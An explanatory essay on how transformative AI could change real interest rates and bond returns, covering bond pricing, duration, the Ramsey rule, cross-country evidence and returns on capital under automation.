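# How Transformative AI Could Change the Expected Returns of Bonds

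## How real interest rates determine what a bond returns

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower, usually a government or a company, promises set payments on set dates, and the bond's price changes daily as investors trade it. Advanced AI could change bond returns by changing the interest rates at which people are willing to lend. In most standard economic models, rates rise if people come to expect much faster growth or fear human extinction. Higher rates lower the prices of existing bonds and raise the return on bonds that investors buy afterwards. Other mechanisms, such as a glut of savings, push rates down, and economists have not settled which effects are stronger.

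Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy or on human survival is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) took the idea from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky and turned it into two cases to model. In the first, aligned AI, which pursues the goals people intend for it, pushes growth of world output above 30% a year, which growth researchers call explosive. They treat this threshold as a rough benchmark. At 30% a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with 35 years at 2%. In the second case, unaligned AI causes human extinction.

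*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) uses a lower threshold for transformative AI, counting any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, whether through consumption or existential risk. The threshold affects how to interpret the evidence, because bond prices could be inconsistent with 30% growth in the next decade but consistent with AI that raises growth from 2% to 4%.

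### From a yield to a price

A nominal interest rate is the rate at which a lender's money grows. Subtracting expected inflation gives the real interest rate, which is the expected growth in what that money can buy. A lender who earns 5% in a year while prices rise by 2% can buy about 3% more at the end of it. Theories of growth and saving concern the real rate.

A bond's yield is the constant annual return that makes its promised payments worth its current price. The link is easiest to see in a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity. If the bond pays one dollar in n years and its yield is y, its price is

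P = 1 / (1 + y)^n

At a real yield of 3%, a 30-year zero-coupon bond that pays one dollar of today's purchasing power costs 41.2 cents. At 4% it costs 30.8 cents, about 25% less. The same rise in yield lowers the price of a 10-year zero-coupon bond by only about 9%, from 74.4 cents to 67.6 cents, because the higher rate compounds for ten years instead of thirty.

Investors call this sensitivity duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. A zero-coupon bond's duration is close to the number of years it has left, here about 29 for the longer bond and just under 10 for the shorter one. Bonds that pay interest before maturity have shorter durations than zero-coupon bonds of the same maturity, because investors receive part of the money earlier.

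Duration is a straight-line approximation to a curve, and for long bonds the curvature, called convexity, is large enough to matter. Using duration alone, the estimated loss on the 30-year zero from a one-point rise in yield is 29%, while the formula gives 25%. If the yield falls to 2% instead, the price rises 34%, to 55.2 cents. An investor facing even odds of a one-point move either way would therefore gain about 4% on average, and investors who know this will accept a slightly lower yield on very long bonds when rates are hard to predict.

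The closest thing to a real bond that most people can buy is a TIPS, a US Treasury bond tied to consumer prices. According to the U.S. Treasury, its principal rises with inflation and falls with deflation. The coupon, the regular interest payment, is a fixed percentage of that adjusted principal. Dealers can strip a TIPS into its separate payments and sell each one as a zero. Because the payments already adjust for inflation, the yield on a TIPS is a real yield, and investors can calculate it without forecasting inflation.

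### A loss for one holder, a better return for the next

When real rates rise, the price of an existing bond falls and new buyers get a higher yield, as two sales of the same bond in 2026 show. On 19 February the U.S. Treasury auctioned a new 30-year TIPS with a coupon of 2.375%. It sold at a real yield of 2.473% and a price of 97.93 per 100 of principal, before the inflation adjustment (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2026). When the Treasury sold more of the bond in August, the real yield was 2.973% and the price was 88.32, according to the financial journalist David Enna (*30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

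The rise of half a percentage point (50 basis points) in the real yield had cost the February buyers 9.8% of the price, which fits a duration of about 20. The half-year coupon offset a little over one percentage point of that loss, leaving a real return of roughly −8.6% in six months on one of the safest assets in the world. Enna attributed the year's rise in real yields mostly to the inflation shock of the war in Iran, along with heavy government and corporate borrowing. An equal rise caused by AI would have lowered the price by the same amount.

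The August buyers will earn 2.973% a year above inflation if they hold the bond to 2056. February's buyers, if they also hold it to 2056, will still earn the 2.473% real yield they bought at, provided they can reinvest the coupons at that rate. An unexpected rise in real rates therefore causes a loss for people who already own bonds and raises the expected return for people who buy afterwards. Much of the confusion about whether AI is "good" or "bad" for bonds comes from mixing up these two effects.

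Holding a bond to maturity does not undo the loss from a rise in yields. Suppose an investor buys the 30-year zero for 41.2 cents just before its yield jumps from 3% to 4%. Its price falls to 30.8 cents and then grows at 4% a year, but it reaches the value the investor had planned on only at maturity, when it pays $1. The investor therefore earns a below-market return of 3% a year for thirty years, which turns each dollar invested into $2.43. A dollar invested one day later, at 4%, grows to $3.24.

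Investors who hold shorter bonds can end up with more money when yields rise. Suppose an investor saving for the same thirty years holds a 10-year zero when all yields jump from 3% to 4% and stay there. The bond immediately loses 9% of its value, but it still pays in full in year ten, and the investor can reinvest the money at 4% for the remaining twenty years. The final sum is 21% larger than if yields had stayed at 3%. A lasting rise in rates generally helps investors whose horizon is longer than the duration of their bonds and hurts those whose horizon is shorter.

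A rise in real rates that investors foresee is already in a bond's price, so only an unexpected rise lowers the bond's return. Suppose every investor knows that short-term real rates will stay at 3% for ten years and then move to 6% permanently. A 30-year zero-coupon bond would cost 23.2 cents today, a yield of 5.0%. Ten years later, with twenty years left to run, it would yield 6% and cost 31.2 cents. Its yield would have risen by one percentage point, but its owner would still have earned 3% a year, the same as short bonds paid.

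A bond's expected return is the probability-weighted average of its possible returns over a stated period, so it depends on whose probabilities are used. Over one year, a bond returns roughly its starting yield minus its duration times the change in yield. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that news about AI will raise the 30-year yield from 3% to 4% within the year, and otherwise expects no change. A 30-year zero-coupon bond would return −22% if the news came and 3% if it didn't, so this investor's expected return is about 0.5%. An investor who thinks the news is impossible would expect 3% from the same bond at the same price. If enough investors shared the first view, they would sell until the yield rose enough to compensate them, and whoever held the bond while opinion changed would bear the loss.

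### The parts of a yield

Most government debt is nominal, so its yield combines a real yield with compensation for inflation. In early December 2026, the 10-year Treasury yielded 5.07% and the 10-year real yield was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The gap of about 2.2 points is the breakeven inflation rate. If inflation averages more than that over the decade, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) will return more than nominal Treasuries. Over the preceding year, the nominal yield rose by 0.96 points and the real yield by 1.06, so the sell-off came from a rise in real yields rather than in inflation expectations.

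A finer split runs:

nominal yield ≈ expected real short rates + expected inflation + term premium + default risk

Expected real short rates are the average of the short-term real rates that investors expect over the bond's life. Their long-run anchor is the natural rate, or r* ("r-star"), the short-term real rate that people expect once temporary disturbances to the economy have passed. The term premium is the extra return investors require for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. In a nominal bond, it includes compensation for the risk of unexpected inflation. Default risk is the chance that the borrower fails to pay.

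None of these parts can be observed directly, and even a TIPS yield doesn't measure r* exactly, because it includes a term premium and a liquidity premium (TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries). *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses four statistical models that remove term premiums, and in some cases liquidity premiums, to estimate the real short rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The models agree fairly well on the direction of change, but their estimates of the level differ by about a percentage point, which is as large as the entire rise in r* that the paper tries to explain.

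For the return on bonds, it matters a great deal which part moves.

| Part of the yield | What a rise in it means for a later buyer | How AI might move it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected real short rates | A higher real return, but no higher than on a series of short bonds | Up with faster growth, demand for investment or extinction risk; down with precautionary saving or gains that go mainly to heavy savers |
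| Expected inflation | More money but no more purchasing power, if the forecast is right | Down if AI makes production cheaper; up if an investment boom strains capacity |
| Term premium | A higher expected return than on short bonds | Up if the future path of rates or inflation becomes harder to predict |
| Default risk | A higher promised return, much of which only offsets expected losses | Down if growth swells tax revenue; up if AI erodes the tax base |

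Most of the theoretical argument concerns expected real short rates, where the effects could be largest. But if yields fall after good news about AI, researchers cannot conclude that investors expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi list several other possible explanations, including that better public finances make Treasuries safer.

Economists who want to know what investors believe about AI still prefer bonds to the more obvious place to look, the share prices of AI companies. In general the price of a safe real zero is

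P = E[M]

where E stands for the average over possible futures and M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. M is low in futures where people are rich, since another unit of consumption means little to them, and it is zero in futures where nobody is alive to consume. A safe bond pays the same in every state, so its price depends on M alone. A share price depends on M and on the company's profits together, and a rally in chipmakers could reflect either. Chow and colleagues add that the two kinds of transformative AI muddle the signal further. The prospect of extinction lowers share prices, while the prospect of explosive growth raises future profits and also the rate at which investors discount them, with no clear net effect.

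### How the question entered economics

The debate began in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, researchers with ties to Stanford, MIT and Oxford, posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users had argued for years about when transformative AI would arrive. They looked to real interest rates for evidence. People who expect to be far richer in the future, or dead, have little reason to save, so either expectation should push up long-term real rates. The Ramsey rule, a standard formula linking interest rates to growth and impatience, makes this precise. Yet the US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at only 1.6%. It had risen from −0.4% at the start of that year, but the researchers thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were a much more plausible cause than AI.

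The paper concluded from this that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or they were wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that real rates would rise. It leaned towards the first explanation because markets usually absorb public information well.

Chow and colleagues used duration to estimate how much money the second reading implied. A simple model using published forecasts of AI's arrival put the 30-year real rate about three percentage points higher than it would be without AI. Privately held Treasuries were worth some $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise at all maturities would wipe out 12% of their value, or $2 trillion. If only bonds of more than ten years repriced, the loss would be about $1 trillion. For a fund of long TIPS with a duration of 20, the same method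 gave a loss of 60%. That is too high, for the reason given earlier, since a 20-year zero-coupon bond whose yield rises from 1.6% to 4.6% loses about 44%. Chow and colleagues noted that a fuller estimate would have to allow for convexity, and that the bet never pays if catastrophe arrives before other investors change their minds.

The essay became an academic paper in November 2023, with new evidence on growth and real rates across countries. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that economic growth "is not really one thing", so a single growth rate may be a poor guide to how much people want to save. In July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi circulated the first version of their study of bond yields around AI model releases. By 2026, central bankers were discussing the question too. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael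 Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who said he had modestly raised his estimate of r* because of higher productivity. They contrast him with the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, who expects AI to hold down inflation and so leave room for lower rates.

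## Faster growth and the wish to borrow from a richer future

In the speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, Michael Barr gave two reasons why AI would raise r*. Businesses would need more capital to use the technology, and households might save less because they expected stronger wage growth and higher lifetime earnings. The second reason depends on consumption smoothing, people's habit of keeping their spending steadier than their income.

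A 35-year-old who pays a tenth of her salary into a pension has less reason to do so if she becomes convinced that her real income will triple within ten years. She would be giving up spending while she is relatively poor to have more when she is rich. She might stop contributing, or take out a larger mortgage. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, its president, Austan Goolsbee, argued in May 2026 that people who expect faster productivity growth have a reason to spend before the extra output exists, partly because share prices rise in advance and make them feel richer.

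One household can easily borrow against its future income, but a whole economy can't, because the goods of 2036 don't yet exist. If nearly everyone expects to be richer, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so the interest rate rises until borrowing and lending match. In the Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares savings to apples. When the supply of either shrinks, its price rises, and the price of savings is the interest rate.

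The argument depends on growth that people expect but haven't yet received. If AI doubled everyone's income and growth then went back to 2% a year, the motive to borrow would disappear and the real rate would return to its old level. Someone who bought long bonds while rates were high would then make a capital gain.

### From a saving decision to the Ramsey rule

Suppose a person consumes C₀ this year and C₁ next year, and can lend or borrow at a real interest rate r. Saving one more unit today costs her the wellbeing that unit would have given her now. Economists call this marginal utility and write it u′(C₀). Next year she gets back 1 + r units, each worth u′(C₁) to her. She also gives next year's wellbeing a little less weight than this year's, a factor β slightly below one. She has saved the right amount when the cost and the benefit are equal:

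u′(C₀) = β (1 + r) u′(C₁)

This is the Euler equation, which appears in nearly every modern theory of interest rates. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so a higher C₁ lowers u′(C₁) and makes people want to save less at the old interest rate. To restore the balance, r must rise.

To get a number out of the equation, economists need to assume how fast marginal utility falls. The usual choice is u′(C) = C^(−1/σ), which turns the Euler equation into

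(C₁ / C₀)^(1/σ) = β (1 + r)

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that the logarithm of 1 + x is close to x when x is small, gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Pure time preference, ρ (rho), is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing merely because it comes later, and it equals minus the logarithm of β. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. If the rate rises by one percentage point, people choose to have their consumption grow σ percentage points faster. The lower σ is, the more they want a steady standard of living, and the higher the interest rate they need to postpone spending.

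A small economy of identical people shows how the market reaches this rate. Each person has 100 units to consume this year and will have 130 next year, with σ = 1 and β = 1/1.01. At an interest rate of 2%, each would like to consume 114.3 units now and so borrow 14.3, but nobody is willing to lend. At 15%, each still wants to borrow about 7 units. Everyone is content to consume the 100 units they have only when the rate reaches 31.3%. The Ramsey rule gives 31%, which differs slightly because it uses a logarithmic approximation.

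Real people don't know their future consumption, so the general form of the Euler equation takes an average over possible futures:

1 = (1 + r) × E[β u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)]

The expression inside the average is the stochastic discount factor M, and the price of a safe one-year bond is 1/(1 + r), so the equation is the bond-pricing formula P = E[M] again, with an explanation of where M comes from. News that makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none must raise r, because it lowers average marginal utility. If the news makes them richer on average but poorer in some futures, r could rise or fall.

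### How far the rate would rise

As a rough benchmark, Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. If consumption per person grows 1% a year, the real rate is then 2%, not far from what rich countries pay. Growth of 30% gives an unprecedented 31%. They cite a usual range for σ of 0.2 to 2, and the real rate varies a good deal across that range. The table keeps ρ at 1% and applies the rule to three values of σ. Its last column shows what would happen to a 30-year real zero-coupon bond if investors raised their forecast of growth over the next thirty years from 2% to 4%.

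| σ | Real rate at 1% growth | At 2% | At 4% | At 30% | Price change of a 30-year zero if expected growth rises from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 61% | −67% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 31% | −44% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 16% | −25% |

Even in the mildest case, an acceleration far short of explosive growth would cost the holder of a long bond a quarter of its value. If growth rose from 1% to 30%, the choice of σ would hardly matter to someone who already owned the bond, because even with σ = 2 the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond would fall from 64 cents to about one cent. The choice matters much more to later buyers, who would earn 16% a year with σ = 2 and 61% with σ = 0.5. The simple rule is also a poor approximation at this growth rate. Without the log approximation, the Euler equation gives returns of 15% for σ = 2 and 71% for σ = 0.5.

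Economists disagree about σ partly because different kinds of evidence give different values. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists often set it below one, while finance researchers typically set it above one. They cite one estimate of 0.1, based on the loan sizes homebuyers choose when borrowing slightly more would push them into a higher mortgage rate. An elasticity that low would make real rates so sensitive to growth that the Ramsey rule would give a rate of 21% at ordinary growth of 2%. Real rates in rich countries are far lower, so either σ is higher for the people who set bond prices or something else holds the rate down.

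The rule uses the growth rate of consumption per person, while explosive growth is usually defined in terms of world output. The two rates match only if population is stable and people consume a steady share of output. In the early years of an AI boom, much of the extra output could go into data centres and power stations, and consumption would then grow more slowly than output.

A bond's maturity also matters, because its yield depends on growth between now and the date it pays. Suppose investors were certain that growth would stay at 1% for twenty years and then jump to 30%. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, the 20-year real yield would stay at 2%, while the 30-year yield would be about 11.7%, since growth would average 10.7% over that period. In the podcast interview *Basil Halperin*, Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that yields at one, five, ten and thirty years each carry information about growth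 over a different period, along with much else. He also argued that long-term interest rates should rise once investors expect transformative AI, whereas wages would fall only after it had arrived and replaced workers.

### Borrowing limits and finite lives

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone is alike, lives forever and can borrow freely. None of these assumptions is true, and the last is the most doubtful. Many people who expect to be richer can't borrow against that expectation, because no bank will lend to them based on a forecast about AI.

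Chow and colleagues answer with a model that the economist Iván Werning set out in 2015. In its simplest version nobody can borrow and nobody has savings to draw on, so all households spend exactly what they earn. A bond still has a price, because the rate has to fall far enough that even the person keenest to save decides not to. That person is keen because she might lose her income. The interest rate becomes

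r = ρ + g/σ − γ

where γ (gamma) is positive and reflects her income risk. Her fear lowers the level of the rate but leaves its response to growth unchanged. If γ were two percentage points in the benchmark above, growth of 1% would give a real rate of 0% and growth of 30% would give 29%. The rise is 29 points, just as it was when everyone could borrow.

The interest rate depends on the keenest saver, who isn't trying to borrow. When she expects a higher income next year, she has less reason to save, so the rate has to rise to keep her indifferent. Limits on other people's borrowing don't affect this. But the result requires that she shares in the growth and that her risk of losing her income is unrelated to how the economy is doing. Chow and colleagues discuss a more complicated model without the second condition, in which higher future consumption still raises the rate, though the size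 of the effect changes. Andrews and Farboodi say, more cautiously, that similar conclusions hold in some models with incomplete markets. If the gains from AI don't reach the people whose saving sets bond prices, the rate could fall.

In overlapping-generations models, people work when young, live on their savings when old and then die. A simple version assumes σ = 1 and capital that wears out within a generation. The young save a fixed share s of their wages, whatever they expect the future to bring. If α (alpha) is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, wages are a share 1 − α of today's output Y₀, and the young buy capital worth s(1 − α)Y₀. When they are old, that capital earns αY₁, a share of the next generation's output. Dividing one by the other gives their return:

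1 + r = [α / (s(1 − α))] × (Y₁ / Y₀)

In this model, if the next generation's output is 1% higher, the gross return is also 1% higher. Expecting growth doesn't reduce anyone's saving, but the rate still rises because people save out of a small economy's wages and collect their return in a much larger one. Chow and colleagues write the result as the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, plus a term for capital's share and population growth.

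The link to growth also holds in models that treat dislike of risk and willingness to wait as separate traits. But it depends on growth lowering marginal utility, so it weakens or disappears if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with other people's, or if new products keep extra spending as valuable as before.

Few households base their pension contributions on forecasts of AI, but according to Chow and colleagues, growth expectations still affect interest rates even if consumers are short-sighted, as long as financial markets are forward-looking. When Benzell and Fradkin asked whose beliefs count, Halperin said he thinks of the g in the formula as an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, and perhaps also by risk tolerance. On that view, a few thousand engineers who expect rapid growth would move the rate very little unless they controlled a large share of the world's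 savings. Halperin also said that economists' theory of how markets combine conflicting beliefs is underdeveloped.

### The link in inflation-linked bonds and surveys

This formula is widely used, but until recently most researchers who looked for evidence of it in the record of growth and interest rates found little sign of it. Chow and colleagues think this was because of how those researchers measured real rates. Those who used nominal bonds had to estimate expected inflation and subtract it. The paper instead uses the yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. For a larger sample, it subtracts inflation forecasts from ten-year nominal yields. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, whose surveys of professional forecasters cover 89 countries over about thirty years.

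The same surveys ask about growth over the next ten years. The researchers also subtracted compensation for default risk from each yield, estimating it from the price of default insurance. They then used regressions to estimate how much higher the real rate was when forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher. Each range in the table covers separate estimates for GDP growth and consumption growth. R² is the share of the variation in real rates that expected growth accounts for.

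| What Chow and colleagues compared | Coefficient, inflation-linked bonds | Coefficient, nominal yields minus surveyed inflation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of expected growth and real rates | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.21 to 0.27 (linked); 0.01 (nominal) |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
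| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one of the coefficients from the regressions on changes are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust these regressions more than those on levels, because a lasting error in measuring a country's default risk cancels out when they compare that country with its own past. The estimates from changes run from about 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53, so a forecast of one extra percentage point of growth would go with a real rate about half a point higher. In the Ramsey rule the coefficient is 1/σ, so the average implies a σ of about 1.9, close to the bottom row of the earlier table.

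The low R² values mean that growth forecasts explain almost none of the movement in real rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the basic Ramsey equation is "unlikely to be the full story". They are somewhat encouraged that, among the regressions on changes, the fit is best for consumption growth over five years, because temporary disturbances should have faded by then and the theory is about consumption.

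The paper attributes the smaller coefficients for nominal bonds to noise in the measures of inflation and default risk, which is worse in emerging markets. But random noise in the interest rate would lower the R² without by itself pulling the coefficient towards zero. Noise in the growth forecasts would pull it towards zero, so if professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts are an imprecise measure of what investors believe, the true response is larger than 0.53. It could also be smaller, because a third factor, such as an ageing population, may have reduced both growth forecasts and real rates. The evidence is also thinner than the number of observations suggests, because the five-year periods overlap and real rates in rich countries tend to move together.

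For AI, the largest gap in this evidence is that it comes mainly from small changes in expected growth. To keep out erratic data, the researchers dropped every case in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though most results remained significant when they put those cases back. Going from 2% growth to 30% would be a revision of 28 percentage points. At 0.53 per point, that would add about 15 percentage points to real rates, but the data cannot show whether the response stays proportional for such a large change.

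A second piece of evidence comes from comparing real yields with later growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher year-end yields on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster GDP growth over the next decade. Chow and colleagues find the same pattern over fifteen and twenty years where they have the data. This suggests that bond investors had some idea of future growth. For the United States, the 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, which corresponds on their fitted line to 2.6% annual growth over the following decade. They warn against taking that forecast seriously. The US series begins in 1999, so it contains only two non-overlapping decades, and over the whole period populations aged and capital began to move more freely between countries.

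Neither exercise proves that growth expectations cause the change in rates. The November 2023 paper proposed a test using announcements of new patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, but the test was unfinished. The abstract of the December 2024 version, which the blog climateerinvest reposted under the paper's title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), again says that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version more modestly, as showing that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth across countries.

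### Why earlier studies found so little

The best-known sceptical study is *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2015). Hamilton, Harris and colleagues used annual data for 17 countries, going back to 1800 in some cases, and quarterly data for the decades since the Second World War. Higher trend growth went with higher average real rates in only some samples, and even there the relation was modest. They concluded that "the link with growth is weak".

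The American record after 1969 looks even worse for the theory. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015), a summary of the research, compares seven US expansions, measured from one business-cycle peak to the next. Average growth and the average real interest rate were negatively correlated, though leaving out the brief expansion that ended in 1981 makes the correlation modestly positive.

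That episode illustrates the main reply from Chow and colleagues, that the link between growth and real rates depends on the time horizon. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring down inflation. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so when a central bank raises its policy rate, the real rate rises too, people cut their spending and growth slows. High real rates therefore cause slow growth over a few years, while fast growth causes high real rates over decades, once prices have adjusted. A study that uses short-term rates picks up both effects, which have opposite signs. Hamilton and colleagues used short-term policy rates because they wanted to know where the Fed's own rate would settle, and they warned that this rate is distinct from the return on long-term government debt. They tried to remove the business cycle by averaging over whole expansions, but this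 does little when there are only seven averages and a fight against inflation takes up most of one of them.

The second reply concerns expected inflation, which Hamilton and colleagues estimated from past inflation alone, as did Borio and co-authors at the Bank for International Settlements in 2017. Chow and colleagues object that this method looks backwards. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7% and falling. The simplest version of the method would have forecast 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been one percentage point too low. This criticism seems less damaging than the one about horizons. Hamilton and colleagues let their forecasting equation change over time, and for the post-war United States its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the inflation that followed. Last year's inflation is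 a reasonable basis for predicting next quarter's, but a long-term real rate requires a forecast for the next ten years, which is much harder to make that way.

The 2024 study by Rogoff and co-authors, which Andrews and Farboodi also list among those with a modest or negative relation, uses several centuries of data on long-term government borrowing, so the criticism about short-term rates doesn't apply to it. Chow and colleagues point instead to default risk in the historical data, which Paul Schmelzing, one of Rogoff's co-authors, had compiled earlier. Schmelzing's estimates of real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay them. If lending to governments became safer over the centuries, yields would have drifted down as growth picked up, and a true positive link between growth and real rates could look negative.

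*Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2018) compares US real rates with more than thirty variables, mostly from 1890 to 2016. Population measures tracked real rates more closely than economic growth did. Real rates were higher when total hours worked were growing quickly and lower when a large share of the population was aged 40 to 64, the years in which people save most. Both findings fit overlapping-generations models, so they support the general idea that the supply of savings sets the rate. They offer less support for the view that productivity growth, the kind AI would bring, was the main influence in the past.

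Switching to long-term rates may not fully remove the influence of central banks either. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, argues that people base their inflation expectations on what they have lived through and don't foresee that inflation and short-term real rates will later reverse. In his model, long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones, and they can drift for long periods for reasons unrelated to growth. That would help explain the low R² values that Chow and colleagues found even with long-term bonds.

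International lending could also hide the effect. Hamilton and colleagues found that the US real rate tends to return to a long-run average of rates around the world. If savings can cross borders, a country whose prospects improve can borrow from abroad without its own interest rate rising much. If every large economy boomed at once, they would have no outside lender. Comparisons between countries may therefore understate how rates would respond to AI, but there is no past example of such a boom to test this.

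The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hamilton and colleagues thought that other forces, such as financial regulation and asset bubbles, had obscured the link between growth and interest rates, and Chow and colleagues find a link that explains only a small part of the movement in rates. The newer evidence is better suited to bonds because it uses long maturities and measures expectations directly. It suggests that real rates rise by roughly half a percentage point for each extra point of growth. Chow and colleagues argue that growth from transformative AI would be large enough to outweigh every other influence on rates. This is plausible if growth reaches 30%, but less so at lower growth rates. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that even 10% growth would raise rates a lot, but that the effect of 5% growth, compared with the present 2% or 3%, would be hard to detect.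 At half a point per point of growth, that increase would add 1 to 1.5 percentage points to real rates. By his estimate, long-term rates had already risen by three to four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and the central bank's response.

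## Higher returns on capital and the demand for investment

An interest rate also depends on what borrowers can earn with the money, which was the first of Michael Barr's two reasons for expecting AI to raise r*, the neutral rate. In his speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) argued that the AI boom "is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". According to The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026), the Fed's vice-chair, Philip Jefferson, had argued eleven days earlier that lasting increases in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily.

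### What a firm will pay to borrow

A firm that borrows to buy a machine compares what the machine adds to output with what it costs to own. The marginal product of capital (MPK) is the extra output that one more unit of machines, buildings or software produces in a year. Some of that output only makes up for wear and obsolescence, at a depreciation rate δ (delta). In a simple economy without risk or taxes, firms keep buying capital until what is left equals the interest rate:

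r = MPK − δ

To put a number on the marginal product, economists need a rule for how capital and labour combine. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas production function,

Y = K^α (A × L)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the productivity of labour. As before, α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. The marginal product of capital is then αY/K.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with 300 units of capital, and α is 0.3. The marginal product of capital is 0.3 × 100/300, or 10%. Subtracting 7% depreciation leaves a return of 3%. The Ramsey rule gives the same rate when growth is 2%, ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

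If firms double their capital while the workforce and technology stay the same, output rises only to 123, because each worker has twice as much equipment to look after. The marginal product of capital falls to 6.2%, and after depreciation the last machines added lose 0.8% a year. Falling returns like these normally end an investment boom.

### When capital can do the work of labour

Returns fall in this example because labour is scarce, and AI could remove that scarcity. Suppose AI systems can do any job, and 300 units of capital spent on them would do as much work as all the people in the economy. People earn 70 of the 100 units of output, so the first unit spent on AI would earn 70/300, or about 23% a year before depreciation, compared with 10% for other capital. Firms that can earn 23% will want to borrow at 3%, and their competition for savings will push up interest rates.

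If firms could convert their existing capital freely, they would move 120 of the 300 units into AI. Both kinds of capital would then earn 18.1%, or 11.1% after depreciation at the old rate. Doubling the capital stock would not lower this return, because firms would increase artificial workers and their tools in equal proportion. A 30-year zero-coupon bond priced to yield 3% would lose about 90% of its value if its yield rose to 11.1%.

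Partial automation would raise returns less, and for a shorter time. If AI took over enough tasks to raise α from 0.3 to 0.4, the marginal product of capital would rise from 10% to 13.3% at the same ratio of capital to output, and the return would rise from 3% to 6.3%. People would still do some of the work, so the return would fall again as firms invested.

### How savers and firms arrive at one rate

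Consumption growth and the capital stock adjust so that a single interest rate satisfies both the saver's condition, r = ρ + g/σ, and the firm's condition, r = MPK − δ. In any one year the capital stock is nearly fixed, so its marginal product largely determines the rate. A high rate leads people to postpone spending. Their savings add to the capital stock, and the marginal product falls until the rate returns to the level that the Ramsey rule gives for long-run growth. In this model, a one-off increase in the productivity of capital raises real rates for some years but not permanently.

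In the fully automated economy, the marginal product of capital doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so the interest rate stays fixed and growth adjusts to it. With a return of 11.1%, ρ at 1% and σ at 1, people choose consumption growth of about 10% a year. If σ were 0.5, consumption would grow by about 5%, but the interest rate would still be 11.1%. The previous section took growth as given, so σ determined how far the rate would rise, whereas here technology sets the rate and σ determines how fast the economy grows. An estimate of AI's effect on bonds that added a rise in rates from faster growth to a rise from higher returns on capital would therefore be largely double-counting, since in equilibrium they are mostly the same rise.

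The prediction that rates will return to their old level depends on the assumption that households live forever and so will eventually supply any amount of capital at the Ramsey rate. But people who save for retirement and then spend their savings will hold more wealth only if it earns a higher return, so a lasting increase in firms' demand for capital can raise the real rate permanently even if growth stays the same.

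### Why a safe bond earns less than capital

So far the return on capital and the yield on a safe bond have been the same number, but in practice they differ by several percentage points. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, builds three of the reasons into the firm's condition. Rearranged to give the safe real rate, it becomes

r = (1 − τ) × [MPK/μ − δ] − θ

Here τ (tau) is the tax rate on income from capital. The markup μ (mu) is the ratio of prices to costs, which is above one when firms have market power. These firms hold back output to keep prices high, so they stop buying capital while another unit would still add more than it costs. The last term, θ (theta), is the extra return that investors demand for holding risky capital instead of government bonds. Rachel estimates it at 4.5 percentage points today, up from 3 in the 1970s.

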